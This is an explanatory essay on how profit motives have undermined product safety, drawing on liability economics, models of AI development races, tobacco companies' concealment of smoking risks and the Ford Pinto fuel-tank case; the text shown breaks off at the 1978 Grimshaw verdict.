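# When Profit Compromised Product Safety: The Historical Record and Its Lessons for Governing AI

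## Why profit and product safety can conflict

Making a product safer usually takes money or time. The manufacturer has to add a part, run a longer trial, delay a launch, or print a warning that puts some buyers off. Many companies do this without being forced, and a few have built their business on a reputation for safety. Others have sold products they knew to be dangerous, kept the evidence to themselves, or cut testing short. The best-documented cases come from tobacco, cars, medicines and aircraft, and people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now cite them as warnings about the companies that build it. How well the warning fits depends on when a company that wants to make money also has reason to make its product safe, which is an older question in law and economics.

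### When safety pays

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a $25 chainsaw guard that reduces the user's expected accident losses by $100. A buyer who understands this will pay $25 more for a saw with the guard, so the manufacturer will fit it even without a law or lawsuit.

*Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum 2010) sets out the general version. Let x be the care a firm takes, c(x) the cost of making one unit with that care, and h(x) the average harm one unit does. If buyers can see x, they reduce the price they are willing to pay by h(x). The firm therefore pays for the harm through a lower price, even if no court holds it liable. It earns most by minimizing c(x) + h(x), which is also the best level of care for society. The number of competitors does not affect this choice, so a monopolist takes the same care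 with each unit as a competitive industry would, although it sells fewer units.

Buyers sometimes react strongly to reports that a product is unsafe. Polinsky and Shavell report that Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after contaminated capsules killed seven people in 1982, then recovered to 24% after the maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave out coupons. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after an E. coli outbreak in 1996. Audi's American sales fell by 69% in the late 1980s after reports of sudden acceleration, although there may have been no mechanical fault, so buyers can punish a company for a defect that they only believe exists. Polinsky and Shavell chose these cases because sales fell. The cases show that customers can punish a company severely, but estimating the usual penalty requires measurements across many recalls and accidents.

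The harm in these cases was sudden, easy to trace and widely reported, and the companies wanted to keep selling to the same public for years.

### When it does not

Polinsky and Shavell concede that a harm may barely affect sales when it is small, rare, hard to trace to the product, slow to appear, or concealed. Most of these conditions are forms of *information asymmetry*, in which the seller knows more about a product's dangers than the buyer or the regulator.

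Daughety and Reinganum consider the case where buyers cannot see how much care a firm takes. The price then depends on buyers' guesses about that care, so an extra dollar spent on safety brings in no extra revenue, and the firm takes the minimum of care. Sensible buyers expect this and pay only what they would for a product made with minimal care, so even a firm willing to make something safer cannot charge more for it. The problem is worse for dangers discovered after the sale, because a firm that faces no liability gains nothing by warning people who have already paid.

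One counterargument, from the economics of disclosure, is that companies will reveal their safety records voluntarily if they can prove them cheaply. The safest company discloses first, the next safest follows to avoid looking like the worst, and so on until nearly every company has disclosed. But the less safe companies stay quiet if proof is expensive or nobody independent can check the claim.

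Buyers may also misjudge a risk even when they have the information. In a 1977 model by the economist Michael Spence, as Daughety and Reinganum summarise it, a competitive market without liability produces the wrong level of safety whenever buyers overestimate or underestimate the risk. If sellers must fully compensate every injured buyer, these errors no longer matter, because the price already includes the cost of accidents and buyers do not need to estimate the risk themselves.

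Competition may not cure the error, because a rival may not profit from telling customers the truth. *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising* (Scheffman and Appelbaum, 1980) extended Spence's model to let sellers influence what buyers believe, and found that sellers never profit from correcting them. A seller whose customers think too well of the product would spend money to inform them and then have to cut the price or improve the warranty to keep the sale. Misleading them further can be profitable. The model has a single round of sales and no role for reputation, and Scheffman and Appelbaum accept that reputation and the laws against deceptive advertising would soften the result.

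There is good evidence that buyers misjudge risk in at least one market. *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes* attributes the strong demand for extended warranties to buyers overestimating how often products fail, and shows that people pay less for a warranty once they learn the true failure rate. Because the study concerns overestimates of breakdowns, it provides little evidence on whether people underestimate the chance of injury.

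An *externality* is a cost of a product that falls on people other than its maker, who therefore has little reason to count it. Harm to customers is only partly an externality, because well-informed customers will pay less for a riskier product. Harm to strangers is fully one, because the company loses no sales by injuring people who were never going to buy from it. Polinsky and Shavell give the examples of fishermen after an oil spill and homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes. For this reason, they support liability to strangers much more firmly than liability to customers. They are sceptical of liability to customers because legal expenses exceed a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim, and studies of several widely sold products found no measurable gain in safety from lawsuits.

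### What the courts ask, and who can pay

Courts use two main rules to decide when a company must pay for harm it caused. *Negligence* requires payment only if the company failed to take reasonable care. *Strict liability* requires payment even if the company took reasonable care.

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew was moving barges in New York harbour when a row of them broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody was on board to notice the leak. Had the owner been careless in leaving it empty? Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, answered that the duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size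 of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). The owner is at fault if

B < P × L.

Judge Learned Hand held that someone should have been aboard the barge during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, so its owner could not recover the whole loss. Under Hand's formula, a precaution is due when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. He put no figures into the formula, but it has become the standard way to state when a precaution is due.

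In principle, negligence and strict liability lead to the same care, because a company that must pay for every accident will also buy any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids. In practice, negligence requires the victim to show what the company failed to do, and the company often holds the evidence. Strict liability removes the need for that proof but raises prices. According to *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, negligence can be the better rule where a dominant firm already sells too little.

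Both rules assume that the company can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because nobody can collect more. In Hand's terms, the company compares B with P times its own assets instead of P times the harm. Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company may spend too little on safety, and may build a plant that it should not build at all. The shortfall in care is smaller under negligence, because a company that takes due care escapes liability altogether, which is worth more to it than a somewhat lower chance of being sued.

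Shavell shows that compulsory insurance, the seemingly natural remedy, can either lead a company to take proper care or remove its incentive to take any. If insurers can observe how careful the company is and set premiums accordingly, it takes proper care. If they cannot, a fully insured company in the model takes no care. Shavell also considers minimum asset requirements, liability for parent companies, criminal penalties and direct safety regulation, and finds a drawback in each. Regulation, for instance, is limited by the regulator's ability to write the right rule.

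### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company sells 1 million units of a product with a defect that will kill 1 user in 100,000, or 10 people. A fix would cost $10 a unit, or $10 million in total. If each death counts as a harm of $5 million, the total harm is $50 million. Under Hand's formula, the company should make the fix because its cost per unit (B, $10) is less than the expected harm per unit (P × L, $50).

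Suppose, however, that victims' families recover only a tenth of the harm. Some never connect the death with the product, some cannot prove it, and some settle for little. The company then expects to pay $5 million in compensation, instead of $10 million for the fix, so it saves $5 million by leaving the defect in place. Fixing the defect becomes less expensive only when the company expects families to recover more than 20% of the harm.

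| Share of harm recovered | Expected payout | Cost of fix | Cheaper choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 million | $10 million | Leave the defect |
| 20% | $10 million | $10 million | No difference |
| 50% | $25 million | $10 million | Fix it |

Each of the earlier ideas changes this calculation. If buyers knew the true risk, they would pay up to $50 more for a repaired unit, and the company would fix the defect to earn the higher price. If they believed the risk was one in a million, they would pay only $5 more, which does not cover the fix. A fall in sales that cost the company more than $5 million in profit would also make the fix worthwhile, even if the company had to pay only a tenth of the losses. But if the harm takes long enough to appear, leaving the defect can be cheaper even if every family eventually recovers in full. At an interest rate of 8%, a payout of $50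 million due in 21 years is worth slightly under $10 million today.

In a notorious 1970s memo, Ford's staff compared the cost of a part with a monetary value for deaths. Such a comparison requires someone in the company to have all the figures. In practice, the engineer who knows about a defect and the manager who controls the budget may never have compared their numbers, and whether they did is often the main issue at a later trial.

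### What rivals add

In the simple model of informed buyers, competition does not affect how much care companies take. It matters when finishing first brings a large prize and safety work slows a company down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small model of such a race for AI in *Racing to the Precipice*, and they say it also applies to other technology races.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the system first. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash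 equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by that cut divided by μ. The gain is worth s × e, the difference between winning and watching a rival win. Against it stands the added danger in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two balance at

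s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%.

Knowing more about rivals generally increases the danger. If all capabilities are public, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, and the runner-up tends to be closer when there are more teams. With the same values of μ and e, the chance of disaster rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. However, when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, extra teams lower the danger, because only weak teams gamble and they are unlikely to win. When enmity is low and risk-taking counts for a lot, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge, though it is safest if no team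 knows any capability, even its own.

Newer work agrees with Armstrong and colleagues more about the effect of rivals than about the effect of information. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each developer gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds, so it imposes an externality on the others. Adding developers makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same. In Gan's illustration, three racing developers cross the critical period in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule. Gan takes the 18 months from a published scenario and sets the strength of the contest to produce that pace, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not empirical estimates. Gan also finds that developers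 slow down if all of them publish their findings at once, since then nobody can get ahead. This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because learning how far along a rival is differs from receiving the rival's results. But Gan also cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, which is harder to reconcile with the older result.

People in a race of this kind behave partly as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which paid more but added to the player's own risk of a setback. Contrary to the preregistered prediction, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move.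 They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more often when they had fallen behind. Both patterns came from exploratory analysis and need to be replicated. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not include the harm to others that makes such races worrying.

### Kinds of evidence

These models don't show how often companies face such a choice, or how often they choose badly. The richest evidence comes from disasters. Lawsuits have forced companies to hand over internal documents, and official investigators have reconstructed decisions almost day by day, so outsiders can sometimes read what engineers knew and when. These records are good evidence of knowledge and motive but poor evidence of frequency, because studying only cases that ended in disaster, a problem called *selection on the outcome*, cannot show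 how often the same conditions end well.

Studying only disasters can easily make a common condition look like a cause. Suppose nine in ten manufacturers work under tight deadlines. Then about nine in ten disasters will follow a tight deadline, even if deadlines have no effect on safety. People who expect customers to punish safety failures can make the same mistake by citing companies that lost customers, such as the maker of Tylenol, and overlooking those whose customers never noticed a problem.

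Statistical studies avoid part of the problem by comparing companies under financial pressure with companies that are not, whether or not an accident followed, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Experimenters can assign the pressure at random, but usually to volunteers with little at stake. Evaluations of safety laws compare injuries before and after a rule took effect, so they can overstate the rule's benefit if products or medical care were improving anyway.

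## Tobacco: what the companies' own documents show

Cigarettes usually take decades to kill, and a doctor can rarely prove that one patient's tumour came from smoking. Harm this slow and hard to trace may barely affect sales, and the American cigarette companies also concealed what they knew. Lawsuits later forced them to release millions of internal papers that show how they did it.

### From the first studies to the Frank Statement

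Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, but the evidence that alarmed the industry came in the early 1950s. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a study in which they questioned 649 men with lung cancer and 649 similar patients without it. Only two of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Such a comparison cannot rule out that smokers differ from non-smokers in some other way that causes cancer, and the industry relied on this limitation for decades. The American researcher Ernst Wynder and colleagues added experimental evidence in 1953 by painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice, many of which developed tumours.

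That December the presidents of five companies, including Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds, met to plan a response and hired a public relations firm. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) that they agreed no company would "seek a competitive advantage" by suggesting that its own cigarettes were less risky. The pact blocked voluntary disclosure by keeping any company from going first.

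John Hill, the head of the public relations firm, persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. *TIRC Announced*, a copy in the archive of industry documents, gives the text. The companies wrote that there was no proof smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were harmless. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a respected scientist and advised by a board of scientists with no stake in cigarettes.

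The companies could fairly say in 1954 that scientists disagreed. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who tried the government's fraud case against them, found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that the evidence grew from 1953 but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report of January 1964. *The Landmark 1964 Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, recounts that the report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Kessler also found that the companies recognised the growing evidence internally before 1964 while jointly denying it in public, so the case against them holds even if the science of 1954 was unsettled.

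### How the companies produced doubt

Scientists are used to uncertainty, but officials find it easier to regulate when experts agree. Bero argues in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that the companies exploited this difference. They only had to keep the safety of cigarettes in doubt, not prove it. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in 1969.

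The companies began by deciding what to study. They created the research committee and a second joint body, the Tobacco Institute, and put their own executives on both boards. Some of the money went to ordinary science, which made the companies look like benefactors. Bero reports that before approving a grant, Philip Morris considered whether it would improve the company's credibility. Other money, for "special projects", bought favourable results and witnesses for use in court. The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, paid the Columbia University statistician George Saiger "to seek to reduce the correlation of smoking and diseases" by adding variables. Researchers normally add variables to test whether something other than smoking explains a disease, but Saiger was paid to seek a particular result. He also received $10,873 in 1966 to testify before Congress.

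Lawyers chose many of the tobacco industry's research projects. Law firms that represented tobacco companies paid for studies of genetic factors in lung disease and of the effects of stress and low-protein diets on health. Most of the research was funded without independent scientific review. Individual studies could still be sound. Bero cites reviews which found that industry-funded research tends to favour its sponsor, although its methods are not consistently worse than those of other research. The bias can come from which questions a sponsor funds and which answers it publishes, so a reader who checks only each paper's methods will miss it.

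The companies also kept unwelcome results from publication. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, researchers at Philip Morris, found that rats repeatedly pressed a lever to get nicotine, a standard sign that a drug can be addictive. The company stopped them from publishing and closed their laboratory in 1984. Its lawyers later wrote to both men, accusing them of breaking their confidentiality agreements.

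Brown & Williamson's legal department screened scientific reports from sister companies so that it could claim attorney-client privilege and keep the reports out of *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which a company must hand over internal documents. In 1986 the company's lawyer J. K. Wells wrote that its affiliates abroad should "cease producing information" helpful to people suing it. Kessler found that lawyers took part in every stage of the deception. Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) reprints a passage in which she wrote that they told scientists what research to undertake, vetted papers, and paid friendly witnesses while often hiding the connection.

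The Tobacco Institute carried the message to the public, stating in a 1961 press release that recent research had weakened the claim that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer. In a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer, one of the Institute's executives, described a strategy of encouraging more research as the only way to settle the health question. Panzer also discussed a campaign to suggest that heredity, air pollution or viruses might explain smokers' illnesses equally well.

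More research is always possible, so a demand for it can postpone action indefinitely. The companies used the same approach when scientists began to report harm to non-smokers. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London describe a plan for teams of scientists in key countries to "keep the controversy alive" over second-hand smoke. The industry also sent the US Environmental Protection Agency many objections before the agency classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen in 1992. The agency accepted some as valid and improved its report, but Bero thinks the volume of comments probably delayed the report. The industry later defeated the assessment in court on procedural grounds.

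Companies also promoted voluntary agreements on labels and marketing to head off binding rules and keep their access to governments. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document from a large British-based company showed that the industry knew these agreements did not work.

Nobody can say how many years the companies' conduct delayed regulation, because nobody knows how fast governments would otherwise have acted. American cigarette packs carried a warning from 1966, and a federal ban on television and radio advertising for cigarettes took effect in 1971. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes until 2009.

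### Addiction and "light" cigarettes

In 1963, Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." The D.C. Circuit recounted evidence that the companies studied how cigarette design affects the nicotine a smoker receives, and that they designed their products to create and sustain addiction. In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies still told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

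The companies also sold cigarettes meant to reassure smokers. Filtered brands grew from a tiny share of American sales in 1950 to about half by 1960, and "light" and "low tar" brands followed. The tar and nicotine figures came from a machine that took puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals, but smokers who get less nicotine from each puff tend to puff more often, inhale more deeply, smoke more cigarettes, or cover the small ventilation holes with their fingers or lips.

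Suppose an ordinary cigarette delivers 1 milligram of nicotine and 14 milligrams of tar, and the machine measures half as much of each from a light one. A smoker who wants the full milligram of nicotine can get it by drawing twice as much smoke from the light cigarette, but this also brings the tar back to 14 milligrams.

According to the evidence at trial, the companies knew by the late 1960s and early 1970s that lower-tar cigarettes were unlikely to benefit health. For some time they understood the problem better than regulators and public health researchers did. They promoted these cigarettes to worried smokers anyway, including people thinking of quitting. The information asymmetry was severe because the official measurements misled regulators as well as buyers.

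Kessler concluded that the government had not proved a related accusation, that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. The tobacco record is therefore stronger evidence of concealment than of refusing to pay for a safer design. A chainsaw maker can add a $25 guard and keep selling saws, but a cigarette company that told the truth could expect to lose many customers.

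### The settlement and the racketeering case

By the mid-1990s whistle-blowers had leaked internal papers, and state governments were suing to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In November 1998 the four largest companies, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard, signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states and the District of Columbia. The other four states had settled separately. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and more after that. They gave up billboards, cartoon characters, most branded merchandise and advertising aimed at young people. They also agreed to close three joint research and lobbying bodies and to release millions of documents.

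The payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so the settlement works much like a tax on each pack. The largest companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack within days of signing. Later smokers therefore paid for much of the settlement, although the higher price probably discouraged some people from smoking.

In 1999 the federal government sued nine manufacturers and two trade organisations under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress had aimed mainly at organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 she found that the companies had run a joint scheme to defraud smokers. She found that they had lied about disease, addiction, their control of nicotine, light cigarettes, second-hand smoke and their marketing to the young, and that they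 had suppressed research and documents.

Her remedies were much milder than her findings. During the trial, the appeals court ruled that the government could not use the racketeering law to take the companies' past profits. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* described the result as largely a moral victory. Kessler banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. She also required them to keep their litigation documents public for 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* (2006). The companies argued that the 1998 settlement already restrained them enough. Kessler disagreed, partly because they had not fully complied with it and parts of it were about to expire.

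In 2009 the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding of fraud against the manufacturers and most of the remedies. It dismissed the two trade organisations from the case and sent four points about the remedies back to Kessler's court. Appeals judges may reject a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong, so the D.C. Circuit did not weigh the evidence afresh. In 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

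The corrections took much longer, and the companies fought over their wording. The appeals court refused to make the companies announce that they had "deliberately deceived the American public", but let stand a statement that they had designed cigarettes to maximise addiction, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2015). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict* reports that the corrections reached packs in 2018 and began to appear in about 200,000 shops in 2023, which was 17 years after Kessler's decision.

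About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 11% in 2023, according to federal health surveys. The share had fallen to about 24% by 1998, so more than half of the decline came before that year's settlement. Health warnings, taxes, smoking bans and changing attitudes overlapped with the lawsuits, and the overall trend cannot show how much each contributed.

### Did smokers already know?

The economist W. Kip Viscusi argues that the public knew smoking was dangerous and overestimated the danger. A Gallup poll in 1954 found that 90% of Americans had heard of a study linking cigarettes to lung cancer. In a national survey in 1985, people estimated on average that about 43 of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. Smokers' average estimate was about 37. Viscusi estimated the true figure at between 5 and 10. People who believed the risk was higher were less likely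 to smoke, and young people gave higher estimates than adults.

Viscusi could be right even if the companies lied, because few people may have believed them. But his argument weakens the claim that the lies caused most of the smoking. By his figures, exaggerated fear may even have led too few people to smoke.

The psychologist Paul Slovic replies that a person can give a high estimate of the risk in a survey without understanding it. People smoke one cigarette at a time, and no single one seems to matter. In Slovic's surveys, many young smokers believed that the next cigarette, or even the first few years of smoking, would do little harm. That belief is reasonable for someone who will soon stop, but many underestimated how hard stopping would be. In a later survey, most smokers said they had thought little or not at all about their health when they started. About four in five young smokers,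 and a slightly larger share of adults, said they would not start if they could choose again.

Regret expressed in a survey also has weaknesses as evidence, since a smoker loses nothing by expressing it. Nor does addiction stop every smoker from quitting, as former smokers have outnumbered current ones in the United States since 2002. Viscusi has served as an expert witness for tobacco companies, and Slovic has served as one against them.

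The two sides are partly measuring different things. Viscusi's survey is good evidence that Americans in 1985 associated smoking with lung cancer. It is weaker evidence about the 1950s, when people could have heard of a study without believing it. In 1954, only about four in ten Americans told Gallup that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. Slovic is more convincing about teenagers, who must predict their own addiction as well as the disease. Viscusi's argument also does not cover the externality of second-hand smoke, because a non-smoking spouse or bartender can know the danger exactly and still have to breathe the smoke.

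Internal papers show that the companies knew their customers were misinformed. Viscusi's supporters can answer that the companies had another reason to keep denying the danger, because an admission would have helped people suing them even if every smoker already knew about it.

### What discovery can prove

Documents obtained in discovery are most useful for showing what people in a company knew, and when. Scientists could eventually have worked out from public evidence that light cigarettes brought smokers little benefit, but only internal papers could show that the companies understood this while advertising the brands. That knowledge matters in court because a company that was merely wrong has not committed fraud.

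The papers are also incomplete. Philip Morris destroyed evidence during the government's case. According to the Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, the court found that eleven of the company's senior executives and officers had violated an order to preserve documents, barred them from testifying, and fined the company $2.75 million. Wells's advice in 1986 was meant to prevent damaging research from existing, so the absence of a document does not prove that nobody knew. One frank memo also does not prove what a board of directors believed, so the agreement among thousands of papers from rival companies is more convincing than any single quotation.

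Documents obtained through lawsuits cannot show how common such conduct is, because they come disproportionately from cases where harm has already occurred. The tobacco archive opened only after cigarettes had killed enormous numbers of smokers and people had sued. Bero notes that outsiders have no comparable view of most other industries. Researchers have found similar conduct in some of the industries they could examine. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the sugar industry set up a research body in 1943 to support its position. The tobacco committee, formed 11 years later, hired that body's first scientific director. *The perils of ignoring history* (2009) finds both similarities and differences between the methods of tobacco and food companies. Engstrom and Rabin (2021), in *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*, warn that even tobacco and opioids,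 both addictive and deadly, differ in many ways.

These cases show that the cigarette companies were not the only ones to conceal a danger. To estimate how often companies do this, researchers would also need the internal papers of companies that nobody had a reason to sue.

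## Cars: the Ford Pinto and the General Motors ignition switch

Cigarette companies had no cheap way to make their product safe, but a carmaker can often remove a danger with a part that costs a few dollars. Cars are therefore a better place to look for companies that knew of an affordable fix and refused to pay for it. Critics usually cite two American cases, the Ford Pinto and the General Motors (GM) ignition switch. The Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, had a fuel tank that could burst when another vehicle hit the car from behind. The ignition switch, which GM put in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars in the 2000s, could slip out of position while the car was moving. In the popular version of each story, executives compared the value of the lives at risk with the cost of a fix and decided to save the money.

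### The Pinto as Mark Dowie told it

Mark Dowie's *Pinto Madness*, published in Mother Jones in 1977, made the Ford Pinto notorious. In Dowie's account, Lee Iacocca, the Ford executive behind the project, quickly wanted a car to compete with Volkswagen that would weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. A new model normally took about 43 months, but Ford scheduled the Pinto for just under 25. Making the factory tools took about 18 of those months, so Ford started on them while engineers were still designing the car. When crash tests exposed a weakness in the fuel tank, Ford's $200 million worth of tools made it harder to redesign the car.

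The Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle. In a rear-end collision it could slide forward into the differential, the gear housing in the middle of the axle, where exposed bolts could puncture it. Dowie reported that Ford ran 11 crash tests before production, at an average of 31 miles per hour, and that only three tanks survived. Each of those three cars had been fitted with a one-dollar plastic baffle, a piece of steel, or a rubber lining for the tank. An engineer whom Dowie did not name said that anyone who took the problem to Iacocca would have lost his job.

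A California appeal court later accepted much of the engineering story. Tamura (1981), in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, described a car with only 9 or 10 inches of crushable space behind the axle, less than any other American car had. Prototypes leaked badly at 21 miles per hour, when federal regulators were proposing a rule that cars should survive 20. Cars with the tank above the axle passed at 31. Witnesses at the trial had priced the possible changes:

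| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Smooth housing for the differential | $2.10 |
| Shield between the differential and the tank | $2.35 |
| Stronger bumper | $2.60 |
| Reinforcing beams in the rear structure | $4.20 |
| Nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8 |
| Eight more inches of crushable space | $6.40 |
| Tank above the axle, with a barrier around it | $9.95 |

According to the winning side's evidence, Ford could have combined the beams, the smooth housing, the better bumper and the extra space for $15.30 per car, and the tank would have survived a rear-end collision with a much larger car at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Tamura's opinion includes little of Ford's version of the engineering because an appeal judge reviewing a verdict has to resolve conflicts in the evidence in its favour.

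### What the memo calculated

Dowie's most damaging claim was that Ford delayed the fix because an internal cost-benefit analysis showed it was not worth making. Ford's staff had set the cost of preventing fuel leaks,

12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million,

against the benefit of preventing them:

| Harm avoided | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 180 deaths | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
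| 180 serious burns | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| 2,100 burned vehicles | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All | | $49.5 million |

The legal scholar Gary Schwartz refuted this story in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). Ford wrote the memo in 1973 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that Congress had set up to enforce the 1966 vehicle safety law. The memo argued against a rule the agency was considering on fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's worth of cars and light trucks from every manufacturer in the American market. Ford took the value of a life from NHTSA, which had put the cost of a road death at $200,725 in 1972.

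Dowie reported that Ford had sent the memo to Washington, but he also presented it as the reason Ford left the Pinto unchanged, and that is the version people remember. The Spokesman-Review wrote that recalling the Pinto would have cost $121 million and paying off the victims only $50 million. Ford's staff had actually estimated what the fires cost society as a whole, as Learned Hand's formula requires, not what Ford would pay its victims. By their estimate, the precaution cost $11 a vehicle and prevented about $4 of harm, so Hand's formula would not have required it. Schwartz found it strange that the law should require companies to make this comparison and then treat it as a sign of wickedness. Researchers have since used mock juries to study this reaction to such comparisons.

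Ford's numbers were questionable. Dowie quoted a burn specialist who thought that fires injured ten people for every one they killed, while Ford had assumed one injury per death. With 1,800 burns instead of 180, the benefit rises to about $158 million, more than the cost of the fix. Dowie also complained that a $5.08 rubber bladder would have solved the problem, but even at that price the total cost is $63.5 million, still more than Ford's estimate of the benefit.

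The value of a life matters even more, because the memo's conclusion reverses if a death counts for more than about $690,000. NHTSA's figure consisted mostly of lost earnings. American transport officials now base the value on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, and use a figure of more than $13 million, or nearly $2 million in 1973 prices. The memo is therefore fair evidence of how Ford lobbied, with a low estimate of the injuries and a value of life that suited its case, though it is poor evidence of how Ford designed the Pinto.

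Tamura relied on a different, less well-known document, which comes closest in the Pinto record to showing that Ford deliberately traded safety for money. At a meeting in April 1971, Ford's managers discussed a report on what it would cost to meet the fuel-system rules they expected. Ford's engineers recommended waiting until 1976, instead of 1974, to add either a bladder or a protective "flak suit" for the fuel tank to all of Ford's cars, including the Pinto. The parts cost $4 to $8 a car, and waiting would save $20.9 million. Nobody put a price on a life in the report. But two vice presidents regularly attended these meetings, and one of them chaired this one. Ford did delay the change.

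### How many people died

Dowie wrote that Pinto fires had killed at least 500, and perhaps 900, people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. When NHTSA investigated in 1978, it knew of 27 deaths in rear-end fires. Surdam (2020), in *Anxiety Over Product Safety*, uses estimates of 33 or 41 and concludes that Dowie exaggerated badly, but also thinks Ford's own estimates were biased.

Schwartz also compared the Pinto with its rivals. In 1975 there were 298 deaths from crashes of all kinds for every million Pintos on the road, compared with 288 for the Chevrolet Vega, 333 for the Toyota Corolla and 378 for the Volkswagen Beetle. Pintos made up 1.9% of American cars in 1975 and 1976 and were involved in 1.9% of the fatal crashes with a fire. These figures show that the Pinto was not a uniquely deadly car, but they do not rule out the defect, because rear-end fires cause so few road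 deaths that a car could be several times worse than its rivals in that respect and still look ordinary overall. When Schwartz looked only at fatal fires after rear-end collisions, the Pinto was somewhat worse than other small cars.

Whether the fix was worth making depends on the value assigned to a life. At the memo's value, 27 deaths among roughly 2 million cars come to $2.70 a car, less than the cost of a bladder. At today's value, they come to about $25 a car, well above the $15.30 cost of the package. The true loss per car was probably higher, because the agency's count was incomplete and many of the cars had years left on the road, though no package would have saved everyone.

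### A verdict and an acquittal

In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. Gray died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries. In 1978 a jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and another $125 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish the company.

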